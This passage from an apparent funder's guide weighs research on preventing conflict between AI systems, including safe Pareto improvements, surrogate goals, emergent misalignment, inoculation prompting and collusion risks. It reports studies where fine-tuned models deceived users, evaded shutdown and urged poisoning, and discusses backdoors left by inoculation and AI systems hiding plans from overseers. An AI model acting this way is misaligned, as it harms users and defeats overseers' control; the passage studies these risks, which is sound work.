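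But the scientists had been working for twenty years by then, and the 1996 treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China never ratified it. The technical work gave negotiators an option they lacked in 1963, but governments could still refuse it. A funder of such work should therefore reserve part of the grant for people who know the ministries involved, and bring them in early enough to influence what the researchers build.

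## Choosing research to prevent conflict between AI systems

Research on conflict between AI systems also has to weaken some cause of conflict and reach somebody who will use it, but the likely users are different. The companies that train the most capable models decide how those models negotiate and what they can commit to, so a few of their technical staff may matter more than a foreign ministry. The research community is also small, and much of the work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk and a few academics close to it.

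### Commitments that depend on the other side's code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed the arrangement in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) builds on his work.

With the payoffs from Clifton's arms race, each player loses 1 if both use the same program and it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. A player who switches to a program that always defects loses 2, because the other program then defects too. Game theorists call a stable pair of programs like this a program equilibrium.

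Requiring an exact match is fragile, because even a trivial difference in code would stop two companies' programs from cooperating. Later designs by Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues and by Caspar Oesterheld depend on the other program's behaviour instead. One kind of program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Another simulates its opponent and copies the result, but occasionally cooperates without running the simulation, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

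These are mathematical results about short programs. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and a rival can't tell from reading them what the model will do. A developer could still put a short, readable program in charge of one decision, such as whether to release a payment, and let the other side inspect it. A funder could test this by paying a team to try to make the system act against the program it has shown. If the team succeeds, the other side has no reason to trust the commitment.

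Even perfect commitments of this kind don't settle a dispute over who gets more. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, asks why two AI systems that can read each other's programs would ever make incompatible demands. In the demand game from the earlier section, A could rule out a fight by reading B's program first and demanding 40 whenever B demands 60. But B can anticipate this and add a clause that demands 60 from anybody who reads its program before committing. A may then reasonably prefer not to read B's program first, because reading it gets A 40 for certain, while not reading it gets A about 48.9 on average, with a 1 in 81 chance of a fight.

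The escape clauses discussed earlier have the same weakness. DiGiovanni claims only that good commitment tools don't guarantee compatible demands, not that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is always rational. His claim seems right, and it is the main reason for research that makes a failed negotiation less destructive.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines it as a transformation *f* of the agents' strategies under which every agent does at least as well with *f(p)* as with *p*, where *p* is a combination of original strategies. The word "safe" means that this holds for every *p* in some set, not just for one.

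The idea comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). They consider players who each send a representative to play a game for them and trust its judgement. By default, each player tells its representative to do as well as it can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players could agree on different instructions and be certain that no player would end up worse off. The new instructions would rule out some strategies and change the value the representatives place on each outcome.

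In the demand game, the owners of A and B might agree that if both systems demand 60, the systems will hold a limited contest in which each loses 10 instead of 40. They also tell the systems to negotiate as if each would still lose 40 in a fight. The systems then face the same table of payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands, whatever those are. This assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) lists among the usual assumptions of such proofs.

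If each system still demands 60 one time in nine, each side's expected payoff rises from 48.9 to 49.3. The gain is small because the systems rarely fight in this game. It could be much larger for people with no say in the negotiation. In the version where each fight does them 900 units of harm, they lose about 11 units per game on average, and a contest held inside a simulation could prevent nearly all of that loss.

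Sauerberg and Oesterheld study agreements that the parties can check afterwards by looking at what happened. The simplest is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. The parties can also agree to play a "token game", which has no stakes of its own, and decide in advance how each result will settle the real dispute. Checking afterwards is less technically demanding than reading an opponent's code, but it can detect a breach only after it has happened, so something must still deter breaches.

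People have used similar arrangements. Armies have sometimes let two champions fight in place of everyone else, and warriors of the North American Plains could win honour by "counting coup", which often meant touching an enemy without killing him. DiGiovanni plans to use both examples to explain SPIs to AI companies, and to point out how the examples differ from bargaining between AI systems. Single combat shares a weakness with the trusted war simulator discussed earlier, because the losing champion's army may fight anyway.

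### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to extortion. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in a blog post the following year. An agent adopts a new, harmless goal and treats threats against it as seriously as threats against its original goals. The new goal can be pointless, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of some exact diameter. A threatener can then threaten to make the sphere, and if the negotiation fails, nobody suffers when the sphere is made.

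In the earlier extortion example, a threatener demanded 10 from a target. If the threatener carried out the threat, the target lost 100 and the threatener lost 5. Suppose the target refuses 30% of the time, and the threatener loses only 4 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal.

| Object of the threat | Chance that the target refuses | Threatener's average gain | Target's average loss, by its original values |
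|---|---|---|---|
| What the target really values | 30% | 5.5 | 37 |
| The surrogate goal | 30% | 5.8 | 7 |
| The surrogate goal | 70% | 0.2 | 3 |

If the target gives in equally often to both kinds of threat, the threatener prefers to threaten the surrogate goal, and both sides gain. In the last row, the target gives in less often to threats against the surrogate goal because only a sphere is at stake. The threatener's gain from those threats falls to 0.2, so it goes back to threatening what the target really values and gains 5.5.

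DiGiovanni calls the required property concession equivalence, meaning that the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real one. A system could have this property without any broader change to its values. The surrogate threat should also be slightly easier to carry out, to compensate a threatener who isn't sure the target will take it seriously.

Timing also seems to matter. A system that already has the surrogate goal when it decides how often to refuse has something to lose, so it has a reason not to be reckless. If it decides before it has the goal, knowing that the damage will later fall on a surrogate goal, it has a reason to refuse more often. A company would therefore need to install the goal before the system made any other bargaining commitments. The company could then test the system with matched pairs of threats, one against the surrogate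 goal and one against the original goal, and compare how often it gives in to each. A gap like the one in the table would mean the surrogate goal had failed.

### A guaranteed minimum

Owners can't always agree on instructions in advance, so DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask whether each side would choose an SPI without being asked to. They use *renegotiation programs*, which follow their original bargaining strategy unless the negotiation fails. If it fails and the other side also uses a renegotiation program, each program proposes a less harmful outcome, and both adopt it if their proposals match.

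DiGiovanni applies this to the pair of systems described earlier that demand 50% and 80% of a successor's values, one of which has a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then both try to take over without using the device. This outcome is still bad for anyone nearby, but it is better than one in which the device is used.

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player prefers to use renegotiation and to be willing to renegotiate at least as far as its own worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton summarize the result and describe this minimum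 as each player's least preferred trade.

In the demand game, every efficient outcome gives a system 60, 50 or 40. The minimum, 40, is what it gets by giving in. Without renegotiation, a system would lose 40 in a clash.

The two systems can reach this minimum even if they disagree about what is fair. A says it will accept any fallback that gives B no more than 40, and B says the same about A. A payoff of 40 each meets both conditions, so they can settle on it. These conditions don't encourage stubbornness, because a system that refuses to give in gets no more after a clash than it would have got by conceding. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee anything better than this minimum.

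### Why demands must not change

An SPI is defined by comparing two ways of handling the same original strategies. If the parties instead make higher demands because they expect a less harmful conflict, they can all end up worse off than they were without the SPI. Insurance creates a similar problem when insured drivers take less care.

Suppose each system loses 10 in a clash instead of 40. If B demands 60 with probability q, A gets an average of 60 − 70q by demanding 60 and still gets 50 − 10q by demanding 40. The two are equal when q is 1/6, so each system now demands 60 one time in six instead of one time in nine.

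| Result of a clash | How often each demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Each side's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loses 40 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 81 | 48.9 |
| Each loses 10, demands unchanged | 1 in 9 | 1 in 81 | 49.3 |
| Each loses 10, demands adjust | 1 in 6 | 1 in 36 | 48.3 |
| Each gets 40, demands unchanged | 1 in 9 | 1 in 81 | 49.9 |
| Each gets 40, demands adjust | Always | Certain | 40 |

When each side loses 10 in a clash, the benefit disappears if each side's chance of demanding 60 rises from 11.1% to about 13.6%. In the last row, each side still gets 40 from a clash, so a system that demands 60 gets either 60 or 40, while one that demands 40 gets either 50 or 40. Demanding 60 is never the worse choice, so both systems always do it, and both get 40. The guaranteed minimum holds, but each side is almost 9 points worse off than when a clash was a disaster.

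The figures for adjusted demands assume that each system correctly predicts how often the other will demand 60. DiGiovanni doubts that AI systems would predict each other this well, because they have reasons to commit before they learn much about each other. The table is therefore more reliable for the direction of the danger than for its size.

Renegotiation programs reduce the incentive to demand more, because a system that demands more from a counterpart *because* that counterpart renegotiates loses its right to the fallback. This protects a property DiGiovanni calls "participation independence", which means that a system makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.

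But a system could also demand more from every counterpart because it expects most of them to participate. DiGiovanni's example is a system that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart participates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't. To rule this out, its demands must pass a stricter test, which he calls foreknowledge independence. Suppose A raises its chance of demanding 60% to one in six because it expects an SPI to make any clash less harmful, then meets a B that is unaware of SPIs and still demands 60% one time in nine. They now clash once in 54 games, up from once in 81, and each clash is a real fight. DiGiovanni isn't certain that the stricter test is necessary, and finding out is one of his agenda's priorities.

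### Reasons to opt out

A 2026 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes three obstacles that could lead an agent to refuse an SPI even though all agents would gain if they all used it. One is that making conflict less harmful can give agents an incentive to demand more, so an agent that expects this of its counterpart may prefer not to reduce the harm.

Refusing can also signal aggression. If A turns down a softer form of conflict, B may conclude that A wants to fight. In the demand game, B does best to demand 40 if it thinks the chance that A will demand 60 is greater than one in nine. A then demands 60 and gets it, which is better than the 49.3 or 49.9 it could expect from accepting the softer form.

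The proof avoids this problem with an assumption about beliefs. If A offers the fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder against users of SPIs, then A shouldn't expect B to bargain harder, because B would lose the fallback by doing so. James Faville and Lukas Finnveden point out a gap in this argument. An agent that fears manipulation may ignore the details of its counterpart's program and base its demands on something cruder, such as whether the counterpart uses SPIs at all.

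The remaining obstacle is agreeing on which SPI to use, since there are usually many and each side may insist on the one that favours it. If A will only accept a fallback worth 55 to itself and 45 to B, and B wants the reverse, they have the same kind of disagreement they started with. The guaranteed minimum of 40 each avoids this, provided both sides will accept it.

DiGiovanni lists further doubts about the proof. It assumes that the agents commit independently of each other, though unpublished work suggests that the argument may hold without this assumption. Each agent must also be able to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, which is much harder than checking what it did. An agent using one of the published algorithms offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The fix looks simple, but he has not yet confirmed that it works.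 In July 2026, Macé and colleagues toned down some of their statements about how plausible the assumptions are.

Oesterheld has raised the more basic question of whether an SPI that improves on the default instructions is also the best alternative to them. A's owner might do even better by telling its system to demand 60 whatever happens, if B believed it would do so. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé aim for a result that holds for any set of original strategies, which would partly answer this question.

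SPIs have an exact definition and some encouraging theorems, but nobody has yet shown that realistic AI systems would choose them. A funder could reasonably pay for more theory. It would be too early to pay a company to build a particular SPI into its products, because the wrong version could lead to larger demands.

### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni agrees that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe would probably use SPIs without outside help. This research can make a difference only in cases where they wouldn't. He thinks those cases are worth the effort because the conflicts could be so destructive, and because people or early AI systems might rule out SPIs before anybody understands them.

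In one of his examples, a company makes a sensible safety rule that its AI system can't change its values without human approval. Later, a war between AI systems wipes out humanity. The system can no longer get approval, so it can't adopt a surrogate goal, and threats continue to target whatever it values. The company could have avoided this by making an exception for surrogate goals when the system has no way to consult people.

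The Center hopes to collect many such scenarios and turn them into a short checklist for developers. It also plans a written "pitch" for the technical staff who decide how models are trained and what commitments the models may make. One of its requests is that developers include good explanations of SPIs in training data. DiGiovanni says the goal at this stage is to preserve the option of using SPIs where feasible, without pushing for expensive or far-reaching changes to training.

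His agenda also plans tests for "SPI-incompatible" behaviour. Some check whether a model recommends a commitment that rules out SPIs, or fails to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable. Others look for flaws in its reasoning, such as misunderstanding the definition, refusing an SPI because it is confused about the other side's incentives, treating a disputed question as settled, or failing to look into safer options before a major decision when it has the time and tools to do so.

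Suppose a company asks a model to draft instructions for an agent that will negotiate with a rival over scarce chips, and wants the agent to break off talks for good unless it gets 60% of the chips. Instead of only writing the irrevocable demand, a good answer would point out that the rival may be making one too, and offer a clause that keeps the demand but allows a less harmful fallback.

The work is at an early stage. The agenda includes a preliminary example, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives potential collaborators a workflow and DiGiovanni's rough view of what counts as a clear failure. Clear failures may be rare, so the tests will need many prompts. If one prompt in a thousand produces a failure, researchers need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

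Success would mean that models handle unfamiliar negotiations better. It would be a bad sign if they learned to mention SPIs whenever a prompt resembled the test, or became reluctant to commit to anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that its interventions could excessively delay commitments that would have supported SPIs, so the tests should include cases where the right answer is to commit promptly.

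The Center also wants AI research assistants to do some of the theoretical work. It is developing a benchmark with tasks such as finding places where a document confuses two concepts, repairing a faulty proof and reproducing unpublished results. It plans to keep the benchmark in-house for now, because a company that trained on it might improve its models' general reasoning. DiGiovanni worries less about misaligned assistants sabotaging the research, since an SPI is supposed to benefit them too.

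### The Center's programme from 2025 to 2027

The Center developed these plans over about two years. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) wrote in February 2025 that they wanted the Center to build relationships with AI companies and government AI safety institutes, and to become known for one area of research relevant to s-risks. They expected most of the research to be experiments on language models. By December the Center had settled on two agendas, one on SPIs and one on the characters that language models adopt. In *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, Cook (2025) sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget.

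By then the Center had begun drafting policies to propose to AI companies, and it intended to turn them into concrete, practical requests during 2026. The SPI agenda followed in April. In *2027 SPI agenda plans*, DiGiovanni describes the work he is likely to spend significant time on next, but he is still collecting comments from experts and says he wouldn't be surprised if the priorities changed. Staying open to change is probably right because so many questions about incentives are unresolved, though it may frustrate a funder who wants a fixed list of results.

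A funder should also consider how few people do this work. DiGiovanni wrote most of the Center's SPI publications of 2026. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and one of his two successors left that August. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, its institutional donors include Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A new donor should ask whether one of them would pay the same salary without the new donation.

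### Malicious personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk's other agenda concerns *personas*, the characters that a language model can take on, each with its own tone and apparent motives. Most misaligned systems would not specifically aim to make anyone suffer, but a malicious one might. It might also make threats more readily and be less willing to settle. The Center therefore regards malicious personas as an especially worrying kind of alignment failure.

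They can appear without anyone intending it. Members of the Center worked with Jan Betley and others to discover *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. Across several leading models, including GPT-4o, misaligned answers appeared in as many as 50% of cases.

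When the researchers changed the training data so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misalignment did not appear. This suggests that the models were learning something about the kind of character who would slip insecure code to an unsuspecting user.

Later studies found the effect with much milder training data. Mia Taylor and colleagues collected over a thousand harmless examples of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a measure of success to score highly. After training on them, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about dictatorship, tried to evade shutdown and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained the same model only on expressions of unpopular taste in music, architecture and other areas, and it gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average.

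The connection to conflict is still indirect, because these studies mostly measured what models said in conversation. They did not have the models divide a prize or decide whether to carry out a threat. A model that praises dictators might still negotiate normally. Researchers could test this fairly easily by having the altered models play the demand game and comparing them with the originals.

### Inoculation prompting

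*Inoculation prompting* is the Center's best-known remedy. The developer adds an instruction to the training data that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when people use the model. In a simple demonstration, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training data, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Because the model could produce Spanish by following the instruction, training put less pressure on it to change its general habits.

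The same method reduced emergent misalignment. In separate work, Anthropic found that the method helped against reward hacking and the misalignment that follows from it. So a major developer has already taken an interest in this method, which is not yet true of SPIs.

A company might use the method when it trains an agent on aggressive negotiations, by adding an instruction that the other side's losses count as gains in this exercise. The company would hope that the agent learns negotiating skill without learning spite. Nobody appears to have shown that this works, and inoculation can leave a backdoor, so that a prompt similar to the training instruction brings the unwanted trait back. The opponent in a negotiation writes half of the conversation and could trigger the backdoor by accident or on purpose.

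Researchers at the Center have been trying to stop this leakage with *stratified* inoculation, in which they add the instruction only to doubtful training examples and pair confidently safe ones with varied, ordinary prompts. Safe examples making up 5% of the data were enough to reduce the leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data, once the researchers repeated those examples to fill a quarter of the training positions.

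Another version replaces the instruction with a small add-on trained to have the bad trait. Developers attach it to the model during training and discard it afterwards. In tests across nine set-ups and five families of models, this gave better trade-offs between keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones, though the margins of error were wide. Versions that preserved more of the wanted traits generally suppressed the unwanted ones less.

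### Spite from competitive training

Spite needs separate study because an agent can learn it from games that contain nothing malicious. In a constant-sum game, the players' scores always add up to the same number, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two agents repeatedly divide 100 points. An agent that wants more for itself will behave the same way and earn the same rewards as one that wants less for its opponent, so training on those rewards cannot favor one over the other.

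A selfish agent and a spiteful one behave differently only in games that aren't constant-sum. Suppose an agent can choose 50 points for each side, or 45 for itself and 20 for its opponent. A selfish agent chooses 50. Choosing 45 means giving up 5 points so that the opponent loses 30, so an agent chooses it if it values each point its opponent loses at more than a sixth of a point of its own. Researchers could train one copy of a model on constant-sum games and another on games with room for mutual gain, then offer both this choice.

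The Center has investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games leads to spite in this way, with grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute. It also looked at whether the goals a model forms early in training affect what it learns later. In December 2025 it described this research as unpublished, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the problem is real. An answer would be easy to act on. If competition alone produced spite, AI developers could mix cooperative games into training, and a clear negative result would let funders fund other work.

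Besides making conflict more common, spite could undermine safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), because a party that wants its opponent to suffer losses has less reason to accept a less harmful form of conflict.

### Is this just alignment research?

Sceptics can object that most of this is ordinary alignment work. A company has strong commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from recommending poison. OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up the discovery of emergent misalignment, and they have far more staff and computing power than the Center. And if a system does what its principal wants, it should avoid pointless wars and ask before making irreversible threats.

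Part of the reply is the earlier argument that alignment may not be enough to prevent AI conflict and may not always be necessary. For example, a careful company would adopt the ban on changing values for the sake of alignment, but the ban could leave the system unable to deflect threats. General work on making models obedient would be unlikely to uncover this problem.

The other part concerns which failures to prevent first. Suppose alignment fails in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, and 2 of those 100 involve a malicious or spiteful system. A general programme that prevents a tenth of all failures would leave 90, of which 1.8 would be malicious on average. A programme aimed at malice might leave all 100 failures but cut the malicious ones from 2 to 1. Somebody who mainly wants humanity to survive should choose the general programme, but the targeted one is better if the malicious futures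 are thought to be hundreds of times worse than the others.

The reply is convincing for SPIs, which few people outside this small community study, and for spite in negotiations. It is weaker for research on personas in general. That work may well be valuable, but the large AI companies would probably do much of it anyway, and so far it has produced little evidence about bargaining. A funder who wants to prevent conflict between AI systems would add more by paying for experiments that connect personas to bargaining, starting with a test of whether models trained to compete will give up points to hurt an opponent.

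## Checking for side effects and for projects that serve both aims

A project can address a real cause of conflict, find willing users and still do harm. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe 29 research directions that might make human extinction less likely, and discuss the possible side effects of each. They write that keeping only directions without possible downsides would have left them with "a very empty document". Since a funder therefore can't insist on research that nobody could misuse, it can instead ask applicants how their work might backfire and how they would notice.

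### Collusion

Cooperation and collusion can be the same behaviour. Suppose two shops let AI systems set the price of a product that costs each shop 5 to supply. There are 100 customers, who buy from the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices match. If both shops charge 8, each earns 150. If both charge 9, each earns 200. If one charges 8 and the other 9, the cheaper shop earns 300 and the other earns nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma for the two systems, so agents that have learned to cooperate in such games will hold the price at 9. Together the shops then earn 100 more than they would at 8, all of it paid by their customers.

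Hendrycks and his co-author warned in 2022 that research on cooperation could have "collusion externalities" of this kind. They recommend giving AI systems general dispositions to help, such as a tendency to help strangers, and avoiding skills that would be just as useful to a closed group. The opposite tendency, harming strangers, would not help a cartel. Cooperation can also extend to a large group that newcomers may join, whereas colluders keep to a specific group. Collusion often depends on secrecy, and cooperation often benefits from openness and truth, so they expect work on honest AI to discourage collusion.

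A project would fail this check if it taught copies of a model to recognise one another by a hidden signal and cooperate only among themselves. The programs described earlier that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are worryingly similar. Applicants could test for this by training agents on games in which cooperation hurts nobody, then putting them in the pricing game. If the agents fix prices, the method has taught them to cooperate at the expense of outsiders.

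Some critics think cooperation is too closely linked to collusion to be worth pursuing. Hendrycks and his co-author list this objection but don't fully answer it, and their distinction between cooperation and collusion seems weak in one important case. They hope a group of AI systems could restrain one that seeks power. The group would have to coordinate against a particular outsider, perhaps while hiding its plans, and a cartel needs the same skills. An agent that readily helps strangers might also help another AI system hide something from its overseers.

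They list a second criticism, that cooperation connects agents more closely and so lets failures spread faster. If an error in one agent spreads to 0.5 others on average, and each of those passes it on at the same rate, the error reaches an average of two agents in total, counting the first. If closer cooperation raises the rate to 0.9, the average total rises to ten.

### General capability

Research on cooperation can also make AI systems generally more capable, which means any dangers that come with capability arrive sooner. Hendrycks and his co-author point out that some methods make agents better at games in general, and therefore at cooperative games. They would rather give models an intrinsic disposition to cooperate.

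The Cooperative AI Foundation aims for what it calls differential progress, which means advancing skills that benefit everyone faster than skills that also help an agent deceive or disempower others. Suppose one training method raises a model's score for reaching mutually beneficial deals by 10 points and its score for deceiving opponents by 12, while a second method raises them by 6 and 1. The second method is the better one to fund, even though it improves cooperation less, because it adds much less skill at deception.

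The check is hardest to apply to research on reasoning. At a summer school in August 2026, Caspar Oesterheld suggested improving how language models reason about fair bargaining and ethics, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). A model that reasons better about bargaining will probably reason better about other things, so the Center on Long-Term Risk is keeping its own benchmark in-house.

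A small academic grant adds little to what companies already spend on capability, so funders shouldn't reject every project that makes a model slightly more capable. They should reject a project if its only measured result is a higher score and it discusses safety only in a closing paragraph.

### Critch's scepticism

Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020) rates ten fields by how much new contributions would help prevent an existential catastrophe. Critch gives 2 out of 10 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error while interacting, and 8 each to interpretability and accountability. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

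His main reason was that companies would most likely use the research to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines that might endanger society. He also expected the field to need little outside help, predicting that its neglect score would fall from 4 out of 10 in 2020 to zero by 2030. Hendrycks and his co-author gave cooperative AI the top mark for neglectedness two years later. A reader replied that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. Both claims can be right, since few of those papers may have had anything to do with preventing catastrophes.

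Critch made a partial exception for research that gets separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because it might prevent fleets of AI systems from entering destructive conflicts that also harm people. This reason is close to the AI-conflict rationale. But he worried that even this research could help machines cooperate in ways that exclude humans, who might gradually lose influence to systems that cooperate better and faster.

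His objection applies much more strongly to research that makes groups of agents more effective than to research that measures when they fail. He also thought technical work was most useful when it showed that a rule governments might want to impose was feasible, because companies find it harder to dismiss a demand that someone has already met. That argument supports work on verification, whether the aim is to prevent conflict between people or between AI systems.

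### Threats and promises

A tool that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges this and has given Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, a grant to find ways to measure AI systems' coercive capabilities. The foundation describes some of those capabilities as essential for cooperation too (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025).

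Whether such a tool does more good than harm depends on how people and AI systems use it. Suppose each credible promise allows a trade worth 10 to each side. In the earlier extortion example, with a 30% chance of refusal, each credible threat gained the threatener 5.5 on average and cost the target 37, a net loss of 31.5. The tool then does more good than harm if it supports at least 1.6 promises for every threat. But if carrying out the threat costs the target 100,000 instead of 100, the tool must support about 1,500 promises for every threat. A funder who worries about s-risks should therefore be much stricter about commitment tools than one who is thinking about trade.

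Design can improve the ratio. In *Strengthening Agent Infrastructure*, part of its 2026 funding call, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for commitments that depend on each other, apply only within a limited scope, or can end in a way that others can verify. A promise to disarm that takes effect only if the other side makes the same promise is hard to turn into a threat. Verifiable withdrawal lets a party correct a mistake while giving its counterpart a warning. Arms control treaties, for example, often let a member leave after several months' notice.

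A project would fail the check if it built a tool that let any agent publicly and permanently commit to any action. It might pass if the tool blocked one-sided commitments to cause harm, though someone would have to define harm precisely enough for software to detect it.

### Transparency about facts and about commitments

Transparency can prevent a war caused by hidden information, but the side that reveals the information may gain nothing. In the earlier example, A thought there was a 60% chance that war would do B 30 units of harm rather than 10, so it demanded 90 and risked war. If B could prove the true figure, A would demand 90 if the harm were 30 and 70 if it were 10, and there would be no war. A's expected payoff would rise from 74 to 82, but B would get the same as before, 10 in the first case and 30 in the second.

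Transparency can even leave B worse off. If A thought there was only a 40% chance that the harm would be 30, it would make the safe demand for 70, and there would be no war. Proof that the harm would be 30 would then let A take 90, leaving B with 10 instead of 30. So a project on transparency should explain why the weaker side would agree to it, perhaps because the stronger side shares some of its gain.

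Revealing commitments creates a different danger because an agent has more to gain by committing first when others can see its commitment. Suppose only A can commit before the other side chooses in the demand game, and A commits to demanding 60. If B sees this, B demands 40. If B doesn't see it, assume B suspects nothing and demands 60 one time in nine, as before.

| Chance that B sees A's commitment | A's average payoff | Chance of a fight |
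|---|---|---|
| A makes no commitment | 48.9 | 1 in 81 |
| 50% | 54.4 | 1 in 18 |
| 90% | 58.9 | 1 in 90 |
| 100% | 60 | None |

Any chance that B sees the commitment makes committing attractive to A, but fights become rarer only if B sees it more than eight times in nine. Below that level, fights become more common. Full transparency prevents fights but gives A the larger share, so both systems would hurry to commit first.

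A funder should ask what the tool reveals, who sees it and when. A tool that confirms compliance with an existing agreement is usually safer than one that broadcasts demands before any agreement exists. It also matters whether people can see what the systems see. AI systems would find it easier to collude if they could read one another and their overseers couldn't read them, even though Hendrycks and his co-author expect transparency to undercut collusion.

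There is some early work on choosing what to reveal. The winning project at the Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school proposed to study whether changing what two bargaining agents know could produce safe Pareto improvements.

### One dominant AI system or several

The two aims conflict most over whether one AI system should be far stronger than all the others. Such a system would have no equal to fight, but a country that tries to build one gives its rivals a reason to attack before it succeeds.

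Suppose, using invented numbers, that if several countries keep pace with each other, the chance of a catastrophic war between people is 5% and the chance of a catastrophic AI conflict is 0.5%. If one country pushes for dominance, the chances become 8% and 0.1%. A funder who considers the two catastrophes equally bad should oppose the push, because it raises the total from 5.5% to 8.1%. A funder who considers the AI conflict 20 times as bad should support it, because the weighted total falls from 15 to 10. On these numbers, the push is worth supporting only if the AI conflict is more than 7.5 times as bad as the war.

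That comparison leaves out the danger that the dominant system turns against people. Hendrycks and his co-author argue that spreading power among several agents could stop their failures from coinciding. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of turning against people. With one dominant system, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. With five equal systems that fail independently, where at least three must turn against people to overpower the rest, it is about 0.9%. If all five are copies of one model and fail together, the chance is 10% again, and people face the added risk of conflict between AI systems without the protection.

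Governments might escape the dilemma by building one system together, though they would first have to agree on its values. A single research grant will rarely affect any of this, but a funder can still turn down projects that are useful only if one developer gets ahead of the others, and prefer projects that would help whether there is one powerful system or several.

### Loyal and tough negotiators

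An owner wants an AI negotiator that is loyal and gets good terms. Loyalty helps prevent unendorsed conflict, but toughness is a different matter.

Suppose a company sells a tough agent that always demands 60 and has tested it only against agents that always demand 40. In those tests it earns 60, while an ordinary agent would earn 50. Customers buy it until half of all agents are tough. If agents meet at random, a tough agent now earns 10 on average, an ordinary one earns 45, and a quarter of meetings end in a fight. Owners of tough agents would then have a reason to switch back to ordinary ones, unless their agents had already made demands they couldn't withdraw.

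A loyal adviser can also make war between people more likely. In the hidden-costs example, an adviser that cared only about A's expected payoff would recommend the demand that risks war.

It is hard to persuade owners to accept restraint in their AI systems for the same reason. Hendrycks and his co-author ask what military would want AI systems that avoid seeking power if other countries hadn't agreed to the same limit. Companies will pay for tough AI negotiators without charities' help, so charitable money should go to restraint that no owner would choose alone.

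### Where the rationales agree

Verification, restrained commitments and tests of how models behave in disputes serve both aims. Governments need to show that they are respecting a limit on AI training without revealing their models. AI systems need to show what they own, or what their principals have authorised, without revealing their bargaining position. Related cryptographic methods could help with both.

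The ratings below are rough judgements of how much good each type of project could do if it works and its intended users adopt it.

| Project | Conflict between people | Conflict between AI systems | Side effect to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | High: rivals can rely on a promise they can check | High: systems can check claims and compliance | Revealed weaknesses invite larger demands |
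| Conditional, revocable commitments | Medium: could restrain automated defences | High: fewer clashes between fixed demands | Threats become credible too |
| Tests of models in disputes | High, if officials take part | High, if the models can make binding threats | Developers train models to pass the test |
| Forecasts for leaders | Medium: the sides may come to agree on the odds | Low: doesn't stop incompatible commitments | One side becomes secretly overconfident |
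| Cyberdefence | Medium: surprise attacks pay less | Low: blocks some threats but settles no disputes | The tools also help attackers |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Low: people can't easily adopt surrogate goals | High, if the open questions about incentives have good answers | Agents demand more |
| Preventing spite in training | Low: doesn't change human hatred | High: spite makes fights more likely | Agents become too easy to exploit |
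| Tougher negotiating agents | Low: one side's gain is often the other's loss | Harmful: more incompatible demands | Better coercion and general capability |

A specialised project can be a better choice for a funder than one that serves both aims. Suppose a shared project is worth 3 under each rationale, while a specialised one is worth 8 under one and nothing under the other. A funder who gives the rationales equal weight should choose the specialised project, which averages 4. A shared project is most attractive to funders who disagree about the rationales but want to fund something together.

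### A benchmark for language-model negotiators

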